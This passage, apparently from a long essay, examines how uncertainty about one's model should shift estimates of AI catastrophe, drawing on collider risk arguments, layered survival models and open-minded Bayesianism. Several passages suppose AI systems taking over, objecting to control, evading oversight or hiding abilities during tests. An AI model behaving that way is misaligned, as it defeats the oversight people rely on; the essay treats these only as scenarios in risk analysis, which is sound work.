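He does accept one version of Bob's argument. If your model gives 99 per cent, doubt about the model is generally a reason to go lower. His example is close to his own reasoning, though he says the numbers aren't his. Almost every concrete scenario a forecaster can imagine ends in extinction, and the exceptions seem fanciful, so her within-model probability is 0.99. Her model is "almost certainly wrong", but most ways of being wrong about the technology would make matters worse. Some surprises would help, such as regulation that buys ten years, faster progress in working out what goes on inside AI systems, or a scientific community that takes the danger more seriously. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them, and together they have a probability of about 10 per cent, so her all-things-considered probability of extinction is 0.90.

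Going from 99 to 90 looks like a small concession, though it makes survival ten times as likely. To see what it commits her to, put r = 0.99 and p = 0.90 into p = (1 − u)r + uq, with u now the chance that the model is wrong and q the chance of catastrophe if it is. Solving for q gives

q = 0.99 − 0.09/u

| Chance that the model is wrong (u) | Chance of catastrophe if it is wrong (q) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
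| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% |

All four rows end at 90 per cent, but for different reasons. Someone in the top row trusts her model and thinks we are probably safe if it is wrong. Someone in the bottom row hardly trusts her model but thinks the risk is almost as high if it is wrong. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in the model, the first person should lower her forecast from 90 per cent to 9, and the second should barely change hers.

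The forecaster in Langosco's sketch belongs at the bottom, since she thinks her model is almost certainly wrong and still puts the probability of catastrophe at about 90 per cent. Nearly all of her cut from 99 per cent comes from the list of helpful surprises, and Langosco says it is "not an update made from pure uncertainty". He calls the size of the cut debatable. A reader who thinks governments react strongly to frightening events could give the same surprises a combined probability of 30 per cent, which would lower the forecast to about 70.

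If there is no such list, then on Scott Alexander's earlier account q is roughly what you would have believed if you had never heard the argument. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion. He would be much less confident than that, because political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs far more often than once in a billion times. He also answers the objection that a bug is as likely to have made the figure too low as too high. He argues that we start at 50 per cent for an election with two candidates and only good information can carry us far from there, so a flaw in the information sends us back towards 50 per cent.

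Langosco defends high estimates by arguing that 90 per cent isn't much harder to reach than 10, because the baseline risk of extinction from a new technology is close to zero and the hard part is moving away from it. The arithmetic partly supports this. From a baseline of one in a million, Alice needs evidence about 111,000 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one to reach 10 per cent, and evidence only 81 times as likely to get from there to 90. (From a baseline of one in a thousand, the first factor is 111, so the two steps need evidence of similar strength.) But if Alice started from that baseline, she returns to it if her argument fails. Then q is near zero, and a 20 per cent chance of error lowers her estimate from 99 per cent to 79, while a 50 per cent chance lowers it to about 50. To stay at 90, she must be 91 per cent sure that her argument is sound.

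Alice can avoid this by denying that the record of new technologies is the right basis for estimating the risk if her argument fails. She might say that AGI would still be a first attempt at something hard, and that first attempts mostly fail. This repeats the default-failure claim as a claim about q. A commenter named Sol3:2 argued instead that we should expect AI to be safe, because nearly all the technologies that people make for profit turn out somewhere between fine and very good, and there is a massive commercial incentive to make AI useful.

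### The same sum from half a per cent

Bob's principle applies to Bob as well. Suppose he reasons his way to 0.5 per cent, admits a 20 per cent chance that his reasoning is wrong, and gives even odds on catastrophe if it is. Then

p = 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.104

That is about 10 per cent, which was Alice's figure in the first conversation Langosco describes. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that Bob is wrong. The even odds in that case are only an assumption, and Bob may have grounds for something lower. The next table keeps the 20 per cent chance of error and varies those odds.

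| Within-model probability (r) | Overall, if q = 50% | Overall, if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 81.2% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows move towards the middle in both columns, while those in the 10 and 50 per cent rows each change in only one. So before settling on q, a person at 0.5 per cent can be fairly sure that allowing for error will raise her figure, but a person at 10 or 50 per cent can't tell whether it will change theirs.

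Low estimates in the real debate can have this weakness too. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies to a philosophy blogger who had put the chance of takeover by a misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. The blogger listed five ways we might escape, gave them chances of 10, 70, 70, 60 and 20 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones had failed, and multiplied together the chances of failure. Harms thinks the story in which humans stay in charge is as exposed to unknown unknowns as the story in which they don't. He also suggests that the blogger, who accuses the pessimists of overconfidence, may be more confident than they are. With u = 0.2, the 2.6 per cent becomes about 12 per cent if q is one half and about 4 per cent if q is a tenth. These figures exclude the chance of people using AI to cause the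 catastrophe, which the blogger separately put at about 8 per cent.

Allowing for model error doesn't always change an extreme probability, however. Alexander's exception is a fair lottery with a billion players, in which Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. Doubts about how the lottery works don't raise his chance, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. The extreme figure was the starting point, not the result of an argument from a more moderate one, so q equals r even though r is tiny. AI catastrophe would be like this only if its low probability came from the number of alternatives, and Alexander's starship example shows how little we can conclude from counting alternatives.

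### Colliders

The precedent comes from particle physics, where Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the fear that a collider might destroy the Earth, for instance by making a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of running. They based this on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions across the universe for billions of years without visibly destroying the stars.

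If each of the argument's roughly thirty steps has a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the figure the argument yields. One mistake did come to light after the collider had been running for five years, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Correcting for this, they got an even lower limit, under one in a trillion per year. Errors in safety arguments often turn out to be harmless, as this one did, but doubt still raises the overall probability of catastrophe because a few might not be.

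Physicists published no probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main study of that risk, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of misreading a slide is greater than that. Ord and colleagues had no published figure to correct, so they worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to a thousand expected deaths, and suppose only one safety argument in ten thousand as good as CERN's has a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They knew of no argument that it was, and thought it bold to assume so without one. They concluded only that the safety report dealt with r and the decision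 also needed u and q, not that the collider was dangerous.

They applied the formula to the obvious objection that their own reasoning might be flawed. Their worked example had raised a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the risk is still about one in ten million.

They also explain that separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the doubt. The black-hole study, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, has three, and the second and third each cover the case in which the one before fails. Black holes made in a collider should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago and done visible damage. If they are stable and neutral after all, any that could swallow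 the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Langosco's overdetermined failure has the same structure with the sign reversed. Suppose Alice has two independent arguments, each of which makes catastrophe 99 per cent likely if sound and has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is only 4 per cent, so even with q at 54 per cent her total is about 97 instead of 90. This gain depends on the arguments being independent. One of Langosco's commenters thought default failure depended on a single contested picture, in which any accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal. If all Alice's arguments assume this picture, a flaw in it undermines them all, and ten arguments are hardly better than one.

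The collider argument also applies only partly to AI. Ord and colleagues note that the doubts they consider hardly affect a moderate estimate, changing 10 per cent to perhaps 10.001. Doubts about an AI forecast are much larger, often tens of per cent, so they can move a moderate estimate a long way in either direction.

### A wider curve

A forecast is often a probability curve over some quantity, and the event occurs if that quantity passes a threshold. Admitting ignorance then means widening the curve. Suppose engineers expect a river to crest at 4 metres, with a bell-shaped curve and a standard deviation of half a metre. A 5-metre wall is two standard deviations above the centre, so the chance that the water tops it is 2.3 per cent. If the engineers decide they know less than they thought and double the standard deviation to a metre, the wall is one standard deviation above the centre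 and the chance rises to 15.9 per cent.

For a town with a 3-metre wall, the same admission lowers the chance of a flood from 97.7 per cent to 84.1 per cent. For a town with a 4-metre wall, the chance stays at 50 per cent however unsure the engineers become. Widening the bell curve moves every other probability towards 50 per cent but never past it, so the curve's shape builds in a q of 50 per cent. That is reasonable if the engineers are as likely to have guessed too high as too low. If they have missed a blocked culvert upstream, the centre of the curve should move as well.

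Admitting that we know less than we thought about AI raises the probability of catastrophe for people who expect society to withstand the technology's dangers, and lowers it for people who don't. Both effects appear in forecasts of when AI will arrive. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave most of us with a wide spread of possible dates. One commenter on the essay reported that deferring to other people had widened their own distribution, which moved the median date later and raised the probability of a very early arrival. In August 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its coming within nine months. He added that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date that suits them.

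### Two people, two kinds of number

A forecaster who cuts 99 per cent to 90 for model error is correcting a number that left out her doubts about the model, so she hasn't violated conservation of expected evidence. If the 99 had included those doubts, she would have had no reason to expect it to fall.

A forecaster should correct for model error only once. Suppose her model gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is wrong and a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. Her corrected estimate is 90 per cent. If Bob hears that figure and persuades her to apply the same correction again, she drops to 83, and another round takes her to 77. Further rounds would bring her close to 54, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Langosco believes that people who state high estimates have generally made the correction already,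 and Bob can ask her whether she has.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, describes two conventions for reporting beliefs. He uses "Knightian uncertainty" for possible flaws or gaps in your view of the world that you can't account for directly. People who follow what he calls inside view norms report their beliefs without adjusting for this uncertainty, while people who follow Knightian norms adjust for it first. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might put the probability of cooperation at zero under inside view norms, and at 10, 20 or 30 per cent under Knightian norms.

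In Ngo's sample dialogue, one person says that her credence in AI catastrophe is 90 per cent because she sees vanishingly few plausible paths to survival. The other replies that nobody can forecast such paths well enough to justify that much confidence, and both get frustrated. She means the probability that her reasoning yields, but he thinks she is claiming to have allowed for everything she might have missed. He believes that allowance alone should exceed 10 per cent, so her figure sounds absurd to him. They never discuss why she sees so few paths. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky, and he wishes he had been more curious and less annoyed.

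Ngo adds that many people who follow Knightian norms use a crude method. A careful speaker would report three numbers, for "true", "false" and "I can't say". If a forecaster's model gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe and has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, those numbers would be about 79, 1 and 20. In practice, Ngo says, people treat the side they think has the burden of proof as "true" and add the "I can't say" share to "false". If they put the burden on those predicting catastrophe, the forecaster's report becomes 79 per cent, which amounts to assuming that nothing terrible happens if her model is wrong. Someone who puts the burden on those promising safety would turn the same report into 99 per cent. Ngo calls this rounding unprincipled, which is part of why he advises people not to give bare credences in such areas.

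He suggests saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", a claim listeners can examine whatever discount they would apply. He suggests that anyone who must give a number add that it is 90 per cent on their inside view, without the allowance most people would make. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends something similar where the adjustment is for other people's opinions. Its example is a person whose credence is 0.8 on her own assessment and 0.6 once she takes account of her peers. She should usually publish the 0.8, because a listener averaging several opinions would otherwise count her peers' views twice. Geoffrey Hinton gave both kinds of number in a session with the AI evaluators METR in June 2024. His own view was more than 50 per cent, which he lowered to 10 to 20 per cent to allow for the people who disagree with him. Headlines mostly carry the lower figure.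 Ngo distinguishes this sort of modesty from Knightian uncertainty, which would remain even if everyone agreed.

The quarrel over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows how hard his advice is to follow. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but objects to Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 per cent and suggests that such overconfidence may have made the issue less credible. Harms answers this kind of complaint by saying that the book makes a claim about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence with modern methods, but doesn't claim that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who became as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book would be making a mistake.

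Several of Ngo's commenters doubted that better wording would settle much. One thought Cowen and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to reason about AI, and would have disagreed in the same way if Yudkowsky had said "at least 10%". Another objected that a confident pessimist may be very unsure of her model. A third explained that this is possible because doubt about the model lowers her estimate only if the beliefs she would fall back on are reassuring, and the third commenter's own fallback beliefs were not.

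One commenter proposed that forecasters replace the general allowance with a list of circumstances in which their models would break, such as AI research turning out to be hard to run in parallel. Ngo answered that the doubts he cared most about don't fit on such a list. A forecaster can say how far she expects an AI to improve itself, and how unsure she is, but she will find it much harder to allow for the possibility that "self-improvement" is the wrong idea to forecast with. Someone asked in 1823 to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have had the same difficulty, since they could have gone through every science then known without reaching computing.

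## A survival model with a layer for unknown escape routes

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) presents a simple model of AI risk that shows how hard it is to assign a probability to possibilities nobody has thought of. The model starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. We survive only if one of the premises fails, and the paper describes two ways in which each could fail.

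AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity if scientific barriers stop it (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If it does become that powerful, its own goals might still keep it from destroying us ("alignment"), or we may be able to reliably detect and disable any system that aims to do so ("oversight"). The model treats these four layers as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. Every slice has holes, and disaster happens only if the holes line up. The model multiplies together the layers' chances of failure to get the probability of destruction, as the blogger whom Harms criticised did to reach 2.6 per cent.

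They work out the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance each person gives an escape of working if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
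| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist, who gives each of the four escape routes a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working, and it puts the resulting probability of catastrophe at 24 to 81 per cent. The low end should be 32 per cent, because if each route has a 75 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.75⁴, or about 0.316.

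They reject the strong optimist's row because each escape faces an obstacle. Companies are putting money and talent into more capable AI. A ban would have to hold in every country at once, and each country has a motive to cheat. Powerful systems will probably want resources that we want too, and may object to our plans for controlling them. Every method of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and small risks add up over the few thousand years they consider. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 per cent. To get it that low, someone who is 80 per cent sure of one plateau or the other still has to be 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau happened.

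"Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes outcomes where AI takes political control but lets people run their private lives. AI catastrophe includes permanent loss of control, so its probability would be somewhat higher than the probability of destruction.

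### One more slice

The multiplication gives the right answer only if the four escapes are the only ones. Near the end of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues say one could add an option for "other survival stories". They leave this to the reader as an exercise and see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist. They are right about her, because bringing the alignment fan's 21.6 per cent down to 0.01 would take an enormous extra chance of escape. But the moderate optimist is close to their 5 per cent threshold. A fifth escape with a 20 per cent chance of working lowers her figure from 6.25 per cent to exactly 5, and a more likely one lowers it further.

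Marco Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) adds a catch-all slice for unknown escape routes and gives it a 50 per cent chance, the same as the others, which halves the estimate from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent. Grossi then supposes that we discover four equally possible escape routes inside the catch-all. If each of those also gets 50 per cent, there are eight slices and the probability is 0.39 per cent. That is a sixteenth of the original estimate, although all we have done is add a catch-all and divide it. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all any number or range. Since the probability of destruction depends on the catch-all, he thinks we can probably state it only by assuming something about what the catch-all contains.

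His example shows a little less than that. The fall from 3.125 per cent to 0.39 per cent comes from applying the principle of indifference to two different lists. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one unknown escape will work, and then finds that there are four independent ones. She can keep her 50 per cent by giving each of them about 16 per cent. If she gives each of them 50 per cent, the chance that at least one works rises to 94 per cent, so she has become far more hopeful about unknown escapes. Finding four serious possibilities where she expected one vague one might justify some of that increase, and how much would depend on how good they looked.

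But Grossi's extra slice can't raise the estimate, whatever number anyone assigns to it, because it holds only ways of surviving. In the formula p = (1 − u)r + uq, the slice corresponds to u = 1/2, with q fixed at zero.

The estimate might also barely change, because, as Grossi points out, we don't know how unknown escapes relate to the known ones. If the hidden escape depends on the same thing as the others, such as governments acting quickly, it will probably have failed by the time we need it, and the estimate stays close to 6.25. Grossi also argues that nobody can forecast what a new technology will be for. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony. These are good reasons for a large u, but they have no bearing on q.

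### Holes in the slices we have

Grossi makes another change to the model, and this one raises the estimate. Much of our oversight of powerful AI will probably use AI, and if alignment has failed we can't trust the overseers. So he divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, gives each half of the original 50 per cent, and strikes out the half that needs aligned AI. Oversight now works 25 per cent of the time and fails 75 per cent of the time:

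0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 per cent

Then he notices that some methods of oversight amount to a ban, which by this stage has also failed. With three kinds of method and only one still available, oversight has a chance of one in six, and the total is 10.4 per cent. He calls the step from 6.25 to 9.375 "roughly a 33% increase", but it is an increase of half. (The difference is a third of the new figure.)

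His adjustment may also count the same thing twice. In the original model, the 50 per cent is already the chance that oversight works given that alignment and both plateaus have failed. Somebody who reached it by asking what could still work in that situation has already made the adjustment. Grossi's point that oversight and alignment tend to fail together is useful to somebody who wrote 50 because she had no idea. It is a good reason for asymmetry, but it comes from thinking about how oversight works.

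Grossi describes other ways in which one escape route can undermine another. Suppose an AI accident frightens governments into a ban, research funding dries up, and a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Our tools for controlling it would be out of date, and it could learn that people had tried to prevent its existence, which would give it a reason to regard us as a threat. Grossi thinks the model doesn't really represent this. In principle it can, because the probability that oversight fails given that a ban has failed should account for bans that people tried and lost, but someone who assigns 50 per cent to every slice hasn't considered this.

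The model can represent unforeseen possibilities as extra slices or as extra holes in existing slices. Suppose the moderate optimist allows for unforeseen obstacles by cutting each of her four chances of escape from 50 per cent to 40. Her estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.25 per cent to 13. If she also adds Grossi's unknown escape at 50 per cent, it falls to 6.5 per cent, close to where it started.

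### Bounds from above and below

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung suggests a layer that the model may be missing. There might be many superhuman systems, some of them hostile to us and beyond our control, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no human being has ever wiped out humanity, because nobody could do it alone and large groups find it hard to coordinate to do it. The original paper mentions this case and classifies it as an unusual form of oversight.

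Dung replies that it doesn't matter whether the definition of oversight covers rival AIs. If the person estimating the chance of oversight wasn't thinking of them, her figure is too low. He doesn't think an "all other escapes" layer solves the problem either, because nobody can estimate the chance of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. He recommends treating the product of the failure probabilities as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

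In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AIs as a fifth story, with some doubts. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might easily destroy us despite the others, and the friendly ones might be weaker because making them friendly reduced their abilities. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to your party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and putting a chance on each. He could stay away for a reason that isn't on the list, but that would be odd.

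That is a fair description of parties, because hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

### The same model turned over

Now start from the other end. Suppose a person knows of three independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent

She then admits there may be a route she hasn't thought of and gives it the same 5 per cent, which raises her estimate to 18.5 per cent. The table compares her with Grossi's moderate optimist as each adds unknown entries to the list.

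| Unknown entries | Four known escapes, 50% each | Three known routes to disaster, 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 14.3% |
| One | 3.125% | 18.5% |
| Four | 0.39% | 30.2% |

Both people admit that their list is incomplete, but the one with a list of escapes becomes less worried and the one with a list of disasters becomes more worried. A list of escapes sets q at 0, and a list of disasters sets it at 1. Neither person has learned anything about the unknown possibilities, and each would reach the other's conclusion if they exchanged lists.

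Dung suggests using a list of disasters to set a lower bound on the chance of disaster and a list of escapes to set an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. A person who held the beliefs in both columns above would put the chance of disaster at no less than 14.3 per cent and no more than 6.25 per cent. She would have to decide whether she had overrated a route to disaster or an escape.

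The test works only if the figures for the known entries are sound. If her 5 per cent estimates are too high, her "lower bound" is not a lower bound. Still, the test gives her a way to handle her ignorance other than adding some probability for it.

### Many steps or many routes

Carlsmith's argument multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises, so it belongs with the models in which disaster needs several things to happen. People must be able to build AI that pursues power, they must have reasons to build it, it must be hard to make safe, and so on. Philosophers call such a claim conjunctive. With six steps at 70 per cent each, the chance of disaster is 12 per cent, and an overlooked seventh step at the same probability would lower it to 8 per cent. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound, which is true only if his chain has no missing steps.

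In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) argues that survival needs a long series of things to go right. He was answering people who said that his forecast of ruin, more than 90 per cent within our lifetimes, needed a long series of things to go wrong. In his view, researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous time pressure, without leaking the technology. Governments mustn't get in the way. If any one of these requirements fails, we are probably lost, so he calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that it can happen by any of several routes. Six requirements with a 70 per cent chance each leave a 12 per cent chance of survival and an 88 per cent chance of ruin. A seventh at 70 per cent, which nobody had noticed, would raise the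 chance of ruin to 92 per cent.

Soares recognises that a world that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest, so he can't simply multiply the chances of solving each. However many requirements he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that people would be competent enough to solve every problem, his estimate of ruin couldn't exceed 90 per cent. He doesn't expect such competence, and cites the American government's handling of Covid, which included a ban on private testing.

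Soares also admits that some requirements trade off. A good enough technical solution would make a well-run organisation less necessary, so success doesn't strictly require every item on the list. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had left out a step, because the argument assumes that an early rogue AI would beat us. Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that humans are poor at science compared with what is possible, as they had been at Go. In 2017, after about three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the level humans had reached in 2,500 years of play.

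Their disagreement is about what AI could do to us, as it should be. Each way of laying out the problem builds in an assumption about unknown possibilities before anyone considers them. Anyone who finds an overlooked hurdle has to ask whether we or the AI must clear it.

### Why Shimony left it blank

Grossi's doubts about putting a number on the catch-all go back to its inventor, Shimony, who thought scientists should leave room for it but not say how probable it is. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) explains why. Before testing a new hypothesis, scientists judge how plausible it is by comparing it with what other theories imply. The catch-all doesn't come from any theory, so they have nothing to compare. It doesn't predict anything either, so nobody can say how probable an observation would be if the true hypothesis were not on the list.

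They develop Shimony's idea into two versions of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the "silent" version, a person reports only what follows if the truth is on her list, for example that catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance if one of her scenarios is right. In the "vocal" version, she gives the catch-all a letter instead of a number and carries the letter through her calculations. For AI, the probability of catastrophe is then (1 − u)r + uq, with u and q unspecified. If r is 0.2 and she sets u at 0.3 but knows nothing about q, her answer lies between 0.14 and 0.44. If she leaves u unspecified too, it lies between 0 and 1.

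She can still compare listed hypotheses, because the letters cancel when she divides the probability of one by that of another. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. If it does, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, and if it doesn't, 20 per cent. The inspector orders five dishes, and all five test positive. That result is 3.2 million times as probable if the restaurant takes no precautions as if it does, whatever she assumes about the catch-all.

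Then she wonders whether the strips themselves are contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she had started with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips would now be 99.97 per cent likely, and a careless kitchen, which she was practically sure of a minute ago, would be 0.03 per cent likely. This shift happens without her testing another dish. Standard Bayesian reasoning can't reproduce it, because she had divided all her probability between the first two hypotheses, so contaminated strips would have started at zero and stayed there.

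John Earman, a philosopher of science, described a simple repair in 1992. When a new theory turns up, we "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability for it, and the older theories keep theirs. He wasn't satisfied with this, because each new theory can draw only on what earlier ones left in the catch-all, so later theories tend to start with less and less, however good they are.

### When the list grows

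The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, take probability from the old hypotheses instead. They observe that ordinary learning shrinks the set of possibilities a person considers, because each discovery rules something out, but that there are many historical cases where the set grew. Columbus could have allowed for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors couldn't have weighed that danger because they didn't know that mosquitoes carried the disease.

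Their rule is that the new possibility takes its share proportionally from all the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) puts it as an equation. If E and F were both on the old list, then

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ is the person's probability before she thought of the new possibility and π₁ her probability afterwards. If she thought a ban half as likely as a takeover before, she still does.

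The table shows the credences of someone who has listed three possible futures. One column gives her credences after a piece of news, and the next two give them after a new idea. I assign each new idea 0.20 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Future | At the start | She learns that a ban is impossible | She thinks of rival AIs | She thinks of slow surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide ban holds | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
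| Oversight works | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A rogue AI takes over | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rival AIs keep one another in check | not on the list | not on the list | 0.20 | not on the list |
| People hand over control bit by bit, for good | not on the list | not on the list | not on the list | 0.20 |
| **Catastrophe** | **0.20** | **0.29** | **0.16** | **0.36** |

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the news about the ban. At the start she thought there was a 0.30 chance that a ban would hold, which would have lowered her credence in catastrophe to 0, and a 0.70 chance that it wouldn't, which raises it to 0.286. The weighted average is 0.20, her starting credence.

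She can't write the same sum for the new ideas, because she had no earlier probability for having them. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis without learning that any event has occurred. He may still change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true.

Reverse Bayesianism determines how the old entries shrink relative to one another, but not how much probability the new entry gets or whether it is a catastrophe. If the new idea takes a share w of the probability, her estimate goes from p to (1 − w)p if the idea is an escape, and to (1 − w)p + w if it is a disaster. To say that her estimate shouldn't move on average, she needs a further principle about ideas she hasn't had yet. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine what such a principle might be in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), which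 includes chapters on "Awareness Rigidity" and "Awareness Reflection".

Even the part about ratios is disputed. Stefánsson told a Stockholm seminar that he and Steele find the rule "not generally fitting", and they defend a narrower one. Suppose the woman in the table thinks for the first time of AI systems that hide their abilities during tests. She should now trust oversight less, but she has no reason to trust a ban less, so the ratio between them should change. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He argues that a person must work out how the new possibility changes her picture of the old ones before any rule can tell her how to spread her credence.

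Schipper (2025) describes a person who is slightly unsure of her starting probabilities and keeps several alternative sets of them. When she becomes aware of something new, a different set may become the most credible, and she switches to it. The ratios between her old probabilities then change abruptly, even though she has updated each set as Karni and Vierø's rule requires. People whose views on AI changed completely after one argument may be doing something like this, and a rule that only rescales their old credences would not capture it.

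Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that, given enough evidence, a person's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis, provided it was on her list. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of open-minded Bayesianism loses that guarantee for hypotheses added later, though a modified version recovers a form of it.

A person can, however, expect to be surprised without knowing by what. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who know their list is incomplete. In this version, a person's choices reveal how likely she thinks she is to encounter a consequence she can't now describe, and how good or bad she expects it to be. She has to supply both judgments herself, so one person may dread such a consequence while another, equally consistent, looks forward to it.

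## Two reasons offered for expecting surprises to lean one way

A person can consistently expect surprises to be mostly bad or mostly good, so either view needs a reason. Two reasons often come up in arguments about AI, and they support opposite views. One is that surprises usually hurt people who are attempting something difficult for the first time. The other is that people have looked harder for ways AI could go wrong than for ways it could go right, so what they have missed is mostly good.

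### What a reason has to do

A reason for asymmetry has to show that q, the chance of catastrophe given unconceived possibilities, differs from r, the chance given the ones on the list. The claim that most surprises will be bad often doesn't show this. Suppose a forecaster's list gives r = 0.9, and she thinks four in five unforeseen developments would end in catastrophe. She expects most surprises to be bad, but her q is 0.8, so admitting ignorance lowers her estimate. Another forecaster's list gives r = 0.1, and she thinks one in five unforeseen developments would end in catastrophe. She expects most surprises to be harmless, but admitting ignorance should raise her estimate.

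The reason must also do more than restate the estimate. A pessimist who expects things she hasn't thought of to go badly because things generally do has set q equal to r, which is the symmetry assumption. She may be right, but she has no grounds for changing her estimate.

Anyone who gives such a reason must also be able to say what would count against it. By conservation of expected evidence, if she can't name anything that would weaken her belief that surprises lean towards catastrophe, she has no evidence for it either.

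### A first rocket

In 2023 Yudkowsky said on the podcast Bankless that he was certainly wrong about something, but that a good outcome would require him to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time. The builders will be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket "go twice as high on half the fuel" and easier to steer than they had feared.

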